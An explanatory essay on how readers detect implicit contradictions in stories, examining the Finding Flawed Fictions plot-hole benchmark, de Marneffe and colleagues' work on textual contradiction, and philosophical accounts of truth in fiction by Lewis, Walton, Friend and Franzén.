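# Implicit background knowledge in commonsense reasoning: why detecting story contradictions needs a reader's world model and beliefs

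## What is a contradiction in a story, and when does it depend on something unstated?

A story contradicts itself when its sentences cannot all be true together. Sometimes the text alone is enough to show the contradiction, as when a character is an only child in one chapter and has a brother in another. Often, though, readers can see the contradiction only by adding something the author never wrote, such as how long a journey takes or when trees blossom. Philosophers have asked since at least the 1970s what is true in a story beyond what its text states. Psychologists have studied how readers notice inconsistencies, and computer scientists now test whether language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text) can detect them too.

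In this report, the *story world* is everything that is true in a story, whether or not the text states it. *Background knowledge* is whatever a reader brings to the story that the text does not state, including false beliefs and expectations. A *stated contradiction* follows from the story's sentences alone, while an *implicit contradiction* follows only when background knowledge is added to them.

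### Blossom in October

*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) includes a short piece about refugees in the First World War. Families trudge along a road on a rainy late October afternoon, under trees that form "a tunnel of faded green and gold". Then the narrator notices a solitary traveller plodding through "the morning mist, under the high archway of blooming branches". A little later, the sound of guns in Flanders comes through "the crisp morning air".

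The slips are deliberate. The researchers had a language model alter an existing story so that it would contain an error, as material for a test of other models. Their explanation of the error lists three clashes: two between morning and afternoon, and one between blossom and autumn. Written out in full, the argument about the blossom runs like this:

1. It is late October. (stated)
2. The road is within earshot of Flanders. (stated)
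3. In that part of Europe, late October is autumn. (unstated)
4. Roadside trees there do not bloom in autumn. (unstated)
5. So the branches over the road are not blooming. (from 1 to 4)
6. The branches over the road are blooming. (stated)

Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, but line 5 depends on lines 3 and 4. Without them, nothing contradicts line 6. The story's own sentences are logically compatible because there is a *possible world*, meaning a complete and consistent way things could be, in which they are all true of the trees. Some trees do blossom in October, such as the jacarandas in Pretoria. The phrase "faded green and gold" doesn't make the sentences incompatible either, because a reader still has to add that a tree with turning leaves is not also in flower.

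Line 4 isn't strictly true. Horse chestnuts under stress sometimes flower a second time in autumn, and Sclar and colleagues write only that blooming suggests a season that is "typically" spring. The reader's conclusion at line 5 is therefore a *default*, a conclusion people draw unless they have evidence against it.

The clashes between morning and afternoon depend less on unstated knowledge, because anyone who knows English knows that a morning is not an afternoon. But the reader still has to assume that the narrator is describing a single occasion, since refugees could have been passing all day or for several days. The strongest support for this assumption, though not a guarantee, is the narrator's remark that it was "all one vision".

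Other altered stories in the same collection vary widely in how much unstated knowledge a reader needs to find the contradiction. In one Irish tale, the contradiction is about as explicit as it can be in ordinary prose. Some girls let a traveller, Michael Hart, into a house, where he eats a meal. The girls go out, and he says he did not see them again. A few lines later, two men carry in a corpse, and the girls see his fear and stay close by. Later still, they follow him outdoors with worried faces.

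The contradiction in Sir Launcelot's character depends more on what the reader assumes. Early on he is gentle, courteous and glad of other knights' fame, but by the end his aloofness and pursuit of personal glory are helping to sour the court. Sclar and colleagues count this as an error, and the change is jarring to read. Yet the same passage puts "long years" between the two descriptions, and people change, so they contradict each other only if the reader assumes that Launcelot would not have changed this way. Contradictions therefore don't divide cleanly into stated and implicit ones, because the amount a reader must add to the language ranges from almost nothing to a good deal.

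### Kinds of plot hole

A *plot hole* is an unintended gap or inconsistency in a story, so the term covers more than contradictions. Sclar and colleagues report that the narrative theorist Ryan (2009), in *Cheap Plot Tricks, Plot Holes, and Narrative Design*, separates harmless holes from unbridgeable ones, which affect the integrity of the plot. Sclar and colleagues sort plot holes into five kinds, following a division common in advice to writers. The examples below are theirs, and the right-hand column shows what each one requires of the audience.

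| Kind | Example | What the audience has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity error | Dr Watson's war wound is in his arm or shoulder in the first Sherlock Holmes novel and in his leg in the second | He has only one wound |
| Out-of-character behaviour | The wolf meets Little Red Riding Hood in the forest, lets her go, and eats her later at her grandmother's house | A hungry wolf eats at the first chance |
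| Factual error | Jack, a passenger in *Titanic* (1997), talks about having fished on Lake Wissota | The lake did not exist yet |
| Impossible event | Policemen trapped underground for months in *The Dark Knight Rises* (2012) come out clean-shaven | Beards grow, and nobody sent down razors |
| Unresolved storyline | Quaithe, a mysterious figure in *Game of Thrones*, makes prophecies that come to nothing | Prophecies in this sort of story ought to matter |

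Lake Wissota is the clearest case of a contradiction that depends on an outside fact. In *Titanic*, Jack remembers fishing on the lake, but it is a Wisconsin reservoir that was created when a power company finished a dam on the Chippewa River in 1917, five years after the ship sank. Viewers can't detect the contradiction from the film alone, because the film doesn't mention when the lake was created. Nearly every adult in northern Europe could supply the unstated premise about October trees, but few people know the date of the dam, and most of them are locals or people who look for errors in films.

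Both arguments also depend on the unstated assumption that the story world matches the real one in the relevant respect, so that fictional Flanders has ordinary trees and Jack's Wisconsin has the same dams as ours.

The contradiction about Watson's wound also depends on an unstated assumption, even though Conan Doyle wrote down both locations. A soldier can be hit twice, so the two passages clash only if the reader assumes they concern the same injury, as nearly everyone does.

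Sclar and colleagues, citing Ryan, class the wolf's delay in "Little Red Riding Hood" as an unbridgeable hole, since a hungry wolf could have eaten the girl in the forest. But in the Grimms' last edition of the tale, from 1857, the wolf reflects that he must be cunning to catch both the girl and the old woman. The hole appears only in retellings that leave out this thought.

Quaithe's prophecies are different again, because they involve no contradiction, and the sentences about her can all be true together. The audience notices the missing payoff because of a *genre convention*, an expectation that comes from the kind of story this is.

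Sclar and colleagues focus on the *continuity error*, a statement in a story whose negation follows from the rest of the story. They regard this as the most general form of plot hole because out-of-character behaviour contradicts an established trait and an impossible event contradicts an established setting. That is reasonable if "established" can include facts the audience supplies. *The Dark Knight Rises* doesn't need to state that men in Gotham City grow beards, because viewers already assume it.

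### A definition from stated sentences

The first definition in *Finding Flawed Fictions* leaves the audience out. Take a story *f* and the set F = {φ₁, …, φₙ} of its propositions, where a proposition is what a sentence claims, however the author happens to word it. Write isTrue(*f*, φ) when φ holds in the story world of *f*. A proposition φₑ in the story is then associated with a continuity error if

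isTrue(*f*, F ∖ {φₑ}) ⇒ isTrue(*f*, ¬φₑ)

Here F ∖ {φₑ} is everything in F except φₑ, and ¬φₑ is the negation of φₑ. Applying the definition means checking whether the negation of one statement follows from all the others.

The definition fits the Michael Hart example. If we set aside the statement that the girls followed him out of the house with worried faces, the rest of the story still includes his statement that he never saw them again after the meal, which implies that he did not see them at the door. If we instead set aside his statement that he never saw them again, their appearance at the door implies its negation. The definition therefore picks out both conflicting statements but doesn't determine which one was the mistake.

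By this definition, the blooming branches on the October road are not an error, although the researchers list them as one of their three. Without the branches, the scene still has an October afternoon, rain, faded leaves, carts, soldiers and guns. None of these details is about when trees flower, so it doesn't follow from them that the branches are bare of blossom. If we remove the October afternoon instead, nothing follows about the month from the blooming branches alone.

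Sclar and colleagues are open about the shortfall. They note that the definition assumes contradictions drawn from explicit statements, while real readers also use their understanding of the world, and in an appendix they add the reader's beliefs to the premises. (Once beliefs are among the premises, a reader who meets a clash can also give up a belief and keep the statement.)

The definition is somewhat ambiguous on this point. The researchers introduce F as a set of propositions that are *true in the fictional world*, and only afterwards describe them as explicitly stated. If F held everything true in the story world, it would presumably already include the relevant facts about Flemish trees, and the blossom would count as an error. But then somebody would have to decide which unstated facts belong in F, and the definition gives no way to do that.

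A second difficulty comes from classical logic rather than background knowledge. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. In the Michael Hart example, the girls are both gone for good and standing at the door. Even without the harmless detail of the pot on the fire, the story contradicts itself, so it implies that there was no pot. Read strictly, the definition therefore makes every statement in a story with one real contradiction a continuity error. Sclar and colleagues come close to this point in their appendix, where they observe that if no possible world fits a story, any statement is "vacuously" true in it, because there is no world where the statement fails. They call this too harsh a treatment for accidental slips and leave the repair to others. One simple repair would be to find the smallest groups of statements that cannot all be true together and count only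 their members as errors. The statements about the girls would still be errors, but the one about the pot would not.

### Contradiction as readers judge it

Computational linguists had earlier met the problem of unstated premises in news reports. In *Finding Contradictions in Text* (2008), Marie-Catherine de Marneffe, Anna Rafferty and Christopher Manning counted two sentences as contradictory when they are extremely unlikely to be true at the same time. They thought the strict logical definition, which requires that no possible world make both sentences true, was too narrow to be useful. Their example is a pair of sentences in which Sally sells a boat to John and John sells a boat to Sally. Both could be true, since each could have sold the other a boat, but anyone who read them in two reports of one sale would think that one reporter had confused the buyer with the seller. The definition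 therefore also requires the two texts to be about the same event.

De Marneffe kept this approach in her dissertation, *What's That Supposed to Mean?*, but changed the wording to "extremely unlikely to be considered true simultaneously". The added word "considered" bases the test on people's judgments rather than on the world itself, and she argues that this kind of definition fits people's intuitions better than a logical one. Her example is two articles about a factory where police defused some rockets. According to one, 100 people were working inside; according to the other, 100 people were injured. Readers take these to conflict, even though the workers could have been injured without a rocket going off.

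The October blossom passes this test. Hardly any reader would think it likely that a road near Flanders was under blossom in late October, and readers can judge this without writing out lines 3 and 4. But because the test leaves the reader's background knowledge unstated, it doesn't help two readers who disagree about a pair of sentences find the belief they disagree on.

An event in a story can be extremely unlikely without contradicting anything. Victorian novelists relied on coincidences such as an orphan turning out to be the lost nephew of the stranger who takes him in, and other stories include even less likely things, such as a talking wolf. Improbability in a news report is a fair sign that somebody has made a mistake, but in a story it may be deliberate.

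The 2008 paper also sorts contradictions by what gives them away. Some are fairly easy to detect from the wording:

- antonyms, where one text has a word and the other has its opposite;
- negation;
- numbers or dates that do not match.

The rest take more understanding:

- factive and modal words, which mark whether something really happened, as when bombers who "had not managed to enter" an embassy have entered it in the other text;
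- structure, where the same words fill different roles, as when Santer succeeds Delors in one sentence and Delors succeeds Santer in the other;
- subtler contrasts between words or phrases that are not plain opposites;
- world knowledge.

One pair in the world-knowledge group concerns Microsoft. In one text, Microsoft Israel, one of the company's first branches abroad, was founded in 1989, and in the other, Microsoft itself started that year. No word in one text is the opposite of a word in the other, so to see the contradiction, the reader has to know that a company exists for some time before it opens branches in other countries.

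De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning counted the types of contradiction in two sets of examples. The first came from a standard test of *textual entailment*, the relation between two texts when a typical reader of the first would conclude that the second is true. The researchers gathered the second from sources such as news reports and Wikipedia. Contradictions that depend on world knowledge made up 27.5 per cent of the 80 in the first set, more than any other type, but 13 per cent of the 131 in the second. Mismatched numbers were the most common type in the second set, at 29 per cent, as one would expect from hurried casualty counts in news reports.

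Neither figure applies to fiction, and both probably understate how much background knowledge readers use. The world-knowledge label covers contradictions that wording and grammar don't explain, but the other types also require background knowledge. Two death tolls conflict only if they are for the same explosion at the same stage of the search, and the reader usually has to judge whether they are. Background knowledge can also resolve an apparent contradiction. Readers accept a character described as born in Florence on one page and in Italy on another only because they know that Florence is in Italy.

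### Who heard "Rosebud"?

*Citizen Kane* (1941) may have the best-known plot hole in cinema. The newspaper owner Charles Foster Kane says "Rosebud" and dies. A reporter, Thompson, spends the film trying to find out what the word meant. If Kane died alone, no one could know that he said it.

Sclar and colleagues list the scene under continuity errors, credit the example to Ryan, and mark it as harmless. They chose it to show how audiences use common sense. Nobody in the film explains that when people die alone, no one hears their last words, so the audience supplies this knowledge.

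1. Kane says "Rosebud" and dies. (shown)
2. Nobody is near enough to hear him. (unstated)
3. If nobody hears a dying man's last word, nobody can know it. (unstated)
4. So nobody knows Kane's last word.
5. The reporters know Kane's last word. (shown)

Line 3, the piece of common sense that Sclar and colleagues point to, is sound. The weak point is line 2, which they treat as a fact of the film.

In Mankiewicz and Welles's script for *Citizen Kane*, the death scene opens with a very long shot of an enormous bed. Kane says "Rosebud," a glass ball falls from his hand and breaks, and a nurse then draws the sheet over his face. The scene includes no butler, but the script also has no direction stating that Kane is alone when he speaks. Viewers conclude that he is alone because they see nobody else, which is a sensible default when the camera is showing a bedroom.

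Much later Thompson talks to Raymond, the butler. In the June 1940 version of the script hosted by the film site Cinephilia & Beyond, Raymond tells him that the word doesn't mean anything and adds, "I heard him say it." He then describes how Kane dropped the glass ball and it broke on the floor, which matches the details of the opening scene and their order. Raymond still claims to have heard the word in the finished film, as Roger Ebert confirms in *A Viewer's Companion to Citizen Kane*.

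On the viewer-run site Movie Mistakes, people submit errors and others rebut them. The Rosebud complaint appears more than once among the corrected entries, with the correction that the butler says he was in the room.

If Raymond is telling the truth, line 2 is false and the contradiction is gone. The audience needs only a *bridging assumption*, an unstated fact that makes two statements fit together. Here, the assumption is that Raymond was standing somewhere the camera did not show. Ebert is not quite satisfied with this. He writes that Kane seems to be alone, and that the reflection in a piece of the broken glass shows the nurse entering the room, which suggests that she at least was outside when Kane spoke. There is also some reason to distrust Raymond, who in the finished film wants a thousand dollars for what he knows about Rosebud. But a viewer who thinks he is lying is left only with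 a puzzle about how the word got out, not a contradiction. The nurse came in within moments of the death, so she may have been just outside the door and heard him.

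## Which unstated facts hold inside a story's world?

*Citizen Kane* does not establish whether Raymond is in the bedroom when Kane dies, so viewers may imagine him there or not. The film does not establish that Kane has a heart and lungs either, but viewers must assume that he does. Some unstated facts therefore hold in a story's world while others are left open, and only those that hold can produce an implicit contradiction.

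Readers can infer a story's unstated facts by combining what it states with what is true in reality, but they need some way to filter the real-world truths. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) explains that the Holmes stories must exclude the fact that no detective called Sherlock Holmes ever lived at 221B Baker Street. The American philosopher David Lewis proposed three such filters.

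### Lewis's three analyses

In *Truth in fiction*, Lewis (1978) analysed sentences with a stated or implied prefix such as "In the Holmes stories". "Holmes lived in London" is false as history but true with that prefix. To explain why, Lewis treated storytelling as pretence. Conan Doyle pretended to be a doctor named Watson who was publishing true memoirs. Lewis therefore considered the possible worlds where a real Watson tells the same story about a real Holmes, knowing that it is true.

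Lewis requires the teller to know that the story is true because of an objection from the philosopher Saul Kripke. By sheer coincidence, some Victorian detective might have done everything in the stories without Conan Doyle ever hearing of him. The real world would then match the plot, but Conan Doyle's "Holmes" still would not be that man's name. Lewis therefore considers only worlds where someone tells the story as known fact, which excludes the real world because Conan Doyle was making it up here.

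K is the set of worlds where someone tells the story as known fact. One of Lewis's test questions is whether Holmes lives nearer to Paddington or Waterloo Station. As far as Lewis knew, the stories never settle this. In real London, Baker Street, where Holmes lives, is about a mile from Paddington, and Waterloo is across the Thames.

*Analysis 0:* a claim is true in the story if and only if it is true at every world in K.

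On this analysis, the question of whether Holmes lives nearer to Paddington or Waterloo has no answer. K includes worlds with the London we know, but also worlds where a railway company built Waterloo next door to Holmes, and Watson's memoirs are accurate in all of them. So neither claim is true in the stories.

Under *Analysis 1*, a claim is true in the story if and only if some world in K where it is true is more like the actual world, on balance, than every world in K where it is false.

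The Holmes stories add a detective, a landlady and a number of crimes to the actual world, but they don't require a different map of London. A world with these additions and the real map differs less from ours than any world with the same additions and a different map. It is therefore true in the stories that Holmes lives nearer to Paddington than to Waterloo.

In his remaining analysis, Lewis replaced the actual world with what people believed about it. He called a belief "overt" in a community if nearly everyone holds it, nearly everyone thinks that nearly everyone holds it, and so on. The overt beliefs are the *community beliefs*, and a *belief world* of the community is a possible world in which all of them are true. A community has many belief worlds because its shared beliefs leave many questions unanswered.

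Under Analysis 2, a claim is true in the story if and only if, for every belief world of the community where the story arose, some world in K where the claim is true differs less from that belief world, on balance, than every world in K where it is false.

If the community is the Londoners of the 1890s, Paddington is again nearer than Waterloo, because nearly all of them knew which side of the river Waterloo was on. If it includes every reader in Britain, many of whom had never been to London, the question may well stay open. These readers all trusted maps, but that doesn't settle the question, because the maps are accurate in every belief world and London's layout differs between those worlds. Who belongs to the community is also disputed.

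The analyses also disagree about other claims. In the table, "open" means that neither the claim nor its negation is true in the story.

| Claim, where the story does not mention the matter | Analysis 0 | Analysis 1 | Analysis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes has no third nostril | Open | True | True |
| Inspector Lestrade has type O blood | Open | Open | Open |
| Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs at Austerlitz (supposing he really did) | Open | True | Open |
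| Comets are warnings from the gods, in a tale from people who all believe this | Open | False | True |
| Fermat's Last Theorem holds | True | True | True |

Analysis 0 leaves out far too much for most purposes, since even the nostrils are in doubt. All three analyses make every truth of logic and mathematics true in every consistent story, because such truths hold in all possible worlds. (A story that contradicts itself is a special case that Lewis handled separately, since nobody could know such a story to be true and K is empty.)

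Analysis 1 fills the Holmes stories with facts that neither Conan Doyle nor his readers could have known. The fact about Napoleon's hairs is harmless, but other obscure facts can undermine a plot. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band" (1892), Holmes concludes that a snake reached its victim by a bell-rope. The snake is supposedly a Russell's viper, which can't climb ropes. Holmes therefore seems to have got the case wrong in the story, which Lewis recognised as a problem for the analysis. By the same reasoning, Jack in *Titanic* never fished on Lake Wissota, because a passenger inventing a fishing trip is a smaller departure from reality than the lake's dam being built years early.

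Under Analysis 2, Holmes and Jack can both be right, because the community's beliefs don't contradict them. Few Victorians had views about whether these snakes climb, and few people who saw *Titanic* in 1997 knew the age of the lake.

On the other hand, Analysis 2 brings in a community's errors and prejudices. It implies that God exists in a Victorian novel that takes no position on the question, and that women are inferior to men in the novels of a community that believed they were. Analysis 2 also leaves out facts that nobody knew yet. Franzén (2021), in *Fictional truth*, gives the example of Katerina Ivanovna, who has consumption in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*. The novel appeared before anyone had discovered the bacterium that causes the disease. But readers who wonder whether modern medicine could have treated her will surely answer yes, and that makes sense only if she has the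 disease we know.

Lewis didn't choose between the analyses. According to García-Carpintero's *Truth in Fiction Reprised*, Lewis thought each one captured how some people talk about fiction. Analysis 0 suits readers who object to reading anything into a story, and Analysis 1 suits critics who find an Oedipus complex in Hamlet.

All three also assume that every story has a teller who knows what happened. The philosopher Alex Byrne objected in 1993 that some stories contain no intelligent life. Taken literally, Lewis's requirement makes each such story implicitly contradictory, because its world would have to include a teller who reports that no intelligent life exists there.

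### Do the Holmes stories settle the 2016 election?

Analysis 1 seems to make facts about the future true in a story as well. Badura and Berto, in *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision*, ask whether Donald Trump wins the 2016 American presidential election in the Holmes stories. Nothing in the stories conflicts with his winning, so a world with Holmes and the real result should be closer to ours than a world with Holmes and a different result. Badura and Berto object that stories from Conan Doyle's time would then be about Trump. They would also be about flying cars, if those exist in 2160.

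Franzén questions whether the analysis has this consequence, drawing on an older dispute about "what if" statements. Most people would agree that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where he presses the button and the mechanism fails is much more like ours than a world in ruins is. Lewis answered in 1979 that similarity in particular events counts only until shortly before the imagined event. After that, the closest worlds follow laws of nature like ours, whatever happens as a result. On this view, matching the news in 2016 does not make a Holmes world any closer to ours.

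Franzén doesn't claim to know whether Trump would still have won if Holmes had been real. Over more than a century, even small changes in Victorian London might have affected who met whom and who was born, so I think the Holmes stories leave open whether he won.

Franzén argues that even if the result did carry over, it would do no harm. Holmes plays the violin with a bow, but nobody would say the stories are about bows. This seems right to me, and it means that a fact can hold in a story's world without the story being about it.

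Analysis 2 leaves open whether Trump wins the election, since Victorians had no beliefs about it. Badura and Berto object that it is still true in the Holmes stories that he either wins or doesn't. But that is no more informative than saying that Lestrade's blood either is or isn't type O.

### Minimal departure and the Reality Principle

In 1980 Marie-Laure Ryan called the idea behind Analysis 1 the *principle of minimal departure*. In *There is no such thing as pure fiction*, Mikkonen (2011) writes that under this principle readers take a fictional world to be as close as possible to the reality they know, unless something indicates otherwise. This version depends on what each reader knows. Most readers of "The Speckled Band" know nothing about how vipers climb, so the snake causes them no trouble, but a zoologist might have to conclude that Holmes was wrong.

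The philosopher Kendall Walton gave a similar idea a more exact form in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990). For Walton, something is true in a story if readers are supposed to imagine it. Some of these truths, the primary ones, are evident in the work itself, and the others have to come from them by some rule. One candidate is the *Reality Principle*. Where p₁, …, pₙ are the primary truths of a story,

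q is true in the story if and only if, were p₁, …, pₙ the case, q would be the case.

This is close to Analysis 1, but it doesn't require a knowledgeable teller or any particular theory of possible worlds. It gives the same answer about the stations, because Baker Street would still have been nearer to Paddington if a detective had lived there. Walton also described a counterpart to Analysis 2, the Mutual Belief Principle, which uses what the author's society openly believed would have been the case instead of what really would have been.

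Walton concluded that both principles were rules of thumb and that no single principle covers every case. For example, near the end of Joseph Conrad's *The Secret Agent*, a newspaper reports the suicide of a lady passenger from a cross-Channel boat. Mrs Verloc has killed her husband and is terrified of the gallows, and the man she was relying on has just abandoned her and taken her money. Readers have no doubt that she is the passenger, but the Reality Principle doesn't seem to imply it, because if these events had really happened, the report could have been about some other unhappy woman on a boat that night.

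### Friend's Reality Assumption

Friend argues in *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds* that the search for a rule about what is true in a story has overlooked an earlier step. Her *Reality Assumption* is that everything really true is also true in the story, unless the work excludes it. Real-world facts are therefore part of the story from the start, and readers can use them in their inferences. Under the Reality Principle, by contrast, a real-world fact holds in the story only if it would still have been a fact had the story's events happened.

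The difference between the Reality Principle and the Reality Assumption shows in very strange stories. In Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the Earth is a supercomputer that mice created, and spaceships pass through every point in the universe at once. Under the Reality Principle, readers must consider what else would be true if all that were so. Friend argues that so much might be different that we could not justify explaining Arthur Dent's reactions by ordinary human psychology. Yet readers do this, and they even explain the aliens that way. The Reality Assumption lets them drop what they know about how planets form and keep what they know about people.

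Friend has other objections to the Reality Principle. Henry James meant *The Turn of the Screw* as a ghost story, but some critics think the governess who sees the ghosts is deluded. Since deluded people are more realistic than ghosts, the principle seems to settle the matter in the critics' favor. One could add an exception for cases where "relevant interpretive considerations" point elsewhere. But Friend argues that so many considerations might be relevant that reality would no longer limit interpretation much.

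Friend accepts that her own view has some odd results. In Voltaire's *Candide* (1759), the Higgs boson gives particles their mass, and an earthquake will strike California in 1906. She makes this easier to accept by explaining what it means for something to be true in a story. Nobody has to think about the Higgs boson while reading *Candide*. But if readers had to imagine either that it gives particles their mass or that it doesn't, they should imagine that it does. Otherwise *Candide* would be a sort of science fiction in which the laws of physics fail. By the same test, Gulliver has internal organs, but his eyes have no particular colour, because Swift (as far as Friend knows) never mentions it and no real-world fact determines it.

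Friend also argues that a community's shared beliefs can't supply a story's background. Someone who reads Hilary Mantel's *Wolf Hall* and wants to know more about an event at the Tudor court should find out what actually happened. If the background were limited to shared beliefs, she jokes, the reader should take an opinion poll instead. She also cites psychological experiments in which people automatically used real-world knowledge as they read.

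I find her case for starting from reality convincing, but the word "excludes" leaves a lot unexplained. The narrator mentions the blooming branches near Flanders, so the work apparently excludes the real-world fact about October trees, leaving a consistent story about peculiar ones. Lewis's analyses have the same result, because the branches are in bloom in every world where someone tells the scene as known fact. None of these theories alone is enough to identify the blossom as a mistake. To do that, a reader has to set the branches aside and ask what the rest of the scene would lead us to expect.

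### Franzén's defence of the Reality Principle

Franzén thinks philosophers have given up on the Reality Principle too quickly. He mainly proposes that primary truths should include whatever the author communicates, as well as what the text states. If Conan Doyle had written that Watson had fifteen pounds in his pocket, readers would assume he had no more than fifteen, as they would in conversation. Likewise, Conrad would have had no reason to mention the newspaper report if it concerned a stranger. Conrad therefore communicates Mrs Verloc's suicide to his readers, so it doesn't need to be derived using the Reality Principle.

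The same approach helps with the ghosts. Readers who trust the governess count the ghosts among the primary truths and use the principle to work out the rest. Readers who don't trust her count only the fact that she reported seeing them. Franzén doesn't think either reading has to be the correct one. In the snake story, Watson ends his account by saying that it gives the true facts of the case. If we believe him, snakes of that kind can climb ropes in the story's world.

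The hard cases now go into the principle as input, which might look like cheating. Franzén replies that people communicate more than they state all the time, in fiction and elsewhere. He adds that the principle is still needed for facts the author didn't communicate. Conan Doyle neither stated nor hinted that Baker Street is nearer to Paddington, and Dostoevsky couldn't have hinted at a bacterium nobody had discovered.

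I think Franzén's approach succeeds against most of the counterexamples. It also suggests an answer to Friend about *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, because it relies on our ordinary judgments about "what if" statements rather than on a theory of which worlds are closest. Most people would probably say that if the Earth had been a computer created by mice, a man who lost it would still have been upset. But it is hard to tell whether they are working out a consequence or assuming, as Friend would say, that people in the story are like people here.

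The two views are close in practice. Franzén sees little disagreement between them, except that Friend doubts anyone could state a general principle for what is true in stories.

### Why Scrulch breathes fire

Some unstated facts can't come from reality. Lewis imagined a typical tale about a dragon called Scrulch in which the author never mentions that Scrulch breathes fire. Most readers would assume that he does. The word "dragon" might imply it, if breathing fire is part of the word's meaning, but Lewis pointed out that the author could avoid the word and just give Scrulch all the other usual features of a dragon. Analysis 1 gets this wrong because a world without fire-breathing animals is closer to ours. Analysis 2 also gets it wrong for a modern community that doesn't believe in dragons.

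Scrulch breathes fire because dragons in other stories do. In the postscripts to his paper, published in *Philosophical Papers*, Lewis (1983) described fiction as a game of make-believe in which storytellers pretend to pass on history and audiences pretend to learn it. Audiences combine what they learn from different stories, as real students of history combine their sources. We should therefore consider the worlds where everything we have pretended to learn about dragons is honest history, and in the closest of these Scrulch breathes fire. A real convention of the genre thus makes something true in this story, and readers could fairly complain of a plot hole if Scrulch froze to death beside a pile of damp firewood.

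Lewis noticed that combining sources has surprising consequences. If Conan Doyle and Agatha Christie belong to the same game, Holmes could arguably have solved the A.B.C. murders faster than Hercule Poirot. If newspapers belong to it too, Holmes wouldn't have needed the tapes to catch Nixon. The proposal doesn't specify which stories to combine, and they often conflict. Dragons in Chinese stories typically bring rain, so a reader who knows both traditions has to decide which kind of dragon Scrulch is before applying any rule.

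Franzén doubts that conventions like this are a separate source of truth in stories. He suggests that people who think Scrulch breathes fire will also agree that if there had been dragons, they would have breathed fire. People who reject that claim about dragons won't take it for granted that Scrulch breathes fire. He says the same about zombies, which traditionally stumble and don't run. I am not so sure, because people's beliefs about dragons and zombies come almost entirely from stories. As a fallback, Franzén allows that if genre conventions do make things true, they can be counted among the primary truths.

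Friend points out that conventions also cover only a small part of what readers assume. In the Grimms' "The Frog Prince", a princess loses her golden ball in a well, promises a talking frog her love if he fetches it, and then runs away. The convention allows frogs to talk, but readers still need ordinary knowledge to understand why a frog can reach the ball when the princess can't, and why she runs away.

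### Does a reader look for facts or for meanings?

The philosopher Peter Lamarque objected in 1990 that Lewis had misunderstood what readers of literature do. In his view, critics recover meanings within a framework of interpretation, much as one interprets a person's actions, rather than discovering facts about possible worlds. An account based on worlds has trouble with unreliable narrators, point of view and the associations that words carry. It also treats anything a story leaves open as neither true nor false. That may be good enough for Lestrade's blood type, but Lamarque thought it too simple for questions about why a character acts as she does.

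García-Carpintero accepts much of this and still defends Lewis. He blames the idea that an author of fiction is only pretending to report facts. People pretend for many reasons, so pretence doesn't explain why one unstated fact belongs in the story and another doesn't. He prefers to think of authors as offering readers something to imagine, which is close to Walton's view and which Lewis had welcomed in his postscripts. What is true in the story then depends on its correct interpretation. Philosophers disagree about what makes an interpretation correct. Some say it is the author's intention, while Lamarque favours readings that make the most of the work's value. García-Carpintero's defence of Lewis doesn't depend on which is right.

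His example is Julio Cortázar's short story "Continuity of Parks". A man reads a novel that turns out to describe events happening around him, which lead to his own murder. Cortázar never states that the victim in the novel is the man reading it. Readers infer this from the title and the similarity between the two settings. This inference would be hard to explain by imagining someone who tells the story as known fact.

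This defence requires conceding Lamarque's main point, since interpretation now comes first and the possible worlds describe its results. That description is still useful. A novel and a film can share a set of worlds without sharing any sentences, which helps explain how a film can be faithful to a book.

García-Carpintero distinguishes two kinds of gap. Readers of *The Turn of the Screw* may imagine that the ghosts are real or that they aren't, and either can be a good reading, whereas no good reading of the Holmes stories specifies Lestrade's blood type. Friend is more permissive about trivial details and lets readers imagine Gulliver's eyes as any colour they like. Lewis's worlds can represent both kinds of gap, but only an interpretation of the particular story can determine which kind it has.

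## Can a contradiction be defined once the reader's beliefs are included?

The first definition in *Finding Flawed Fictions* does not cover the blossom near Flanders because it leaves out the reader's beliefs. In the appendix, Sclar and colleagues add a second definition that includes those beliefs by combining the first with Lewis's account of unstated facts.

Let *b* be the reader's belief world and B the set of propositions that are true in it. F is again the set of the story's propositions. Write *w*(F, p) for a world where F and p are both true and which is otherwise as close to *b* as possible. The beliefs that survive in the story are then

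TF(F) = {p ∈ B : sim(*w*(F, p), *b*) < sim(*w*(F, ¬p), *b*)}

and a proposition φₑ is associated with a continuity error if

isTrue(*f*, F ∖ {φₑ}) ∧ isTrue(*f*, TF(F ∖ {φₑ})) ⇒ isTrue(*f*, ¬φₑ)

A statement is an error if its negation follows from the rest of the story together with the reader's beliefs that still hold in the story world.

Without the blooming branches, nothing in the scene suggests that the trees are unusual. A world with this scene and ordinary trees is closer to what the reader believes than a world with the same scene and trees that flower in autumn, so the reader still believes that trees don't bloom in October. This implies that the branches are not in bloom, so the definition classifies the statement that they are as a contradiction.

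The printed inequality works only if "sim" measures distance. Sclar and colleagues introduce it as a measure of similarity, but that reverses the intended result: the reader would keep a belief only when giving it up made the story world more like the reader's own. Their explanation in words is correct.

Another small problem is that a possible world is complete, so *b* settles even the number of Napoleon's hairs, and B contains far more than anybody believes. Lewis avoided this by considering every belief world. The same solution works here if we keep a belief only when it passes the test from each of those worlds. Viewers who have never thought about the dam on the Chippewa River then have no belief that could clash with Jack's fishing trip.

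### A ghost, a wound and a bluff

Suppose a novel about a family quarrel is realistic for three hundred pages, and then in the last line the grandmother's ghost appears at the window. Without that line, nothing in the novel suggests ghosts, so the reader still believes there are none, which implies that no ghost was at the window. The definition therefore counts the last line as an error, although most readers would call it a twist. Badura and Berto point out that many Stephen King stories suddenly stop being realistic in this way.

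The result also depends on how often the author mentions the ghost. If the novel adds a sentence in which the ghost waves, neither sentence counts as an error, because removing one still leaves a ghost in the other, and the reader can't keep the belief that there are no ghosts. The same is true of real mistakes. If petals had also drifted down from the trees onto the refugees' carts, neither mention of blossom would count as an error, so repeating a mistake would stop it from counting as one. Removing groups of statements instead of single ones would catch the repeated blossom, but it would also count the ghosts in *A Christmas Carol* as errors, because without its ghost sentences the book is about a miser in an ordinary London.

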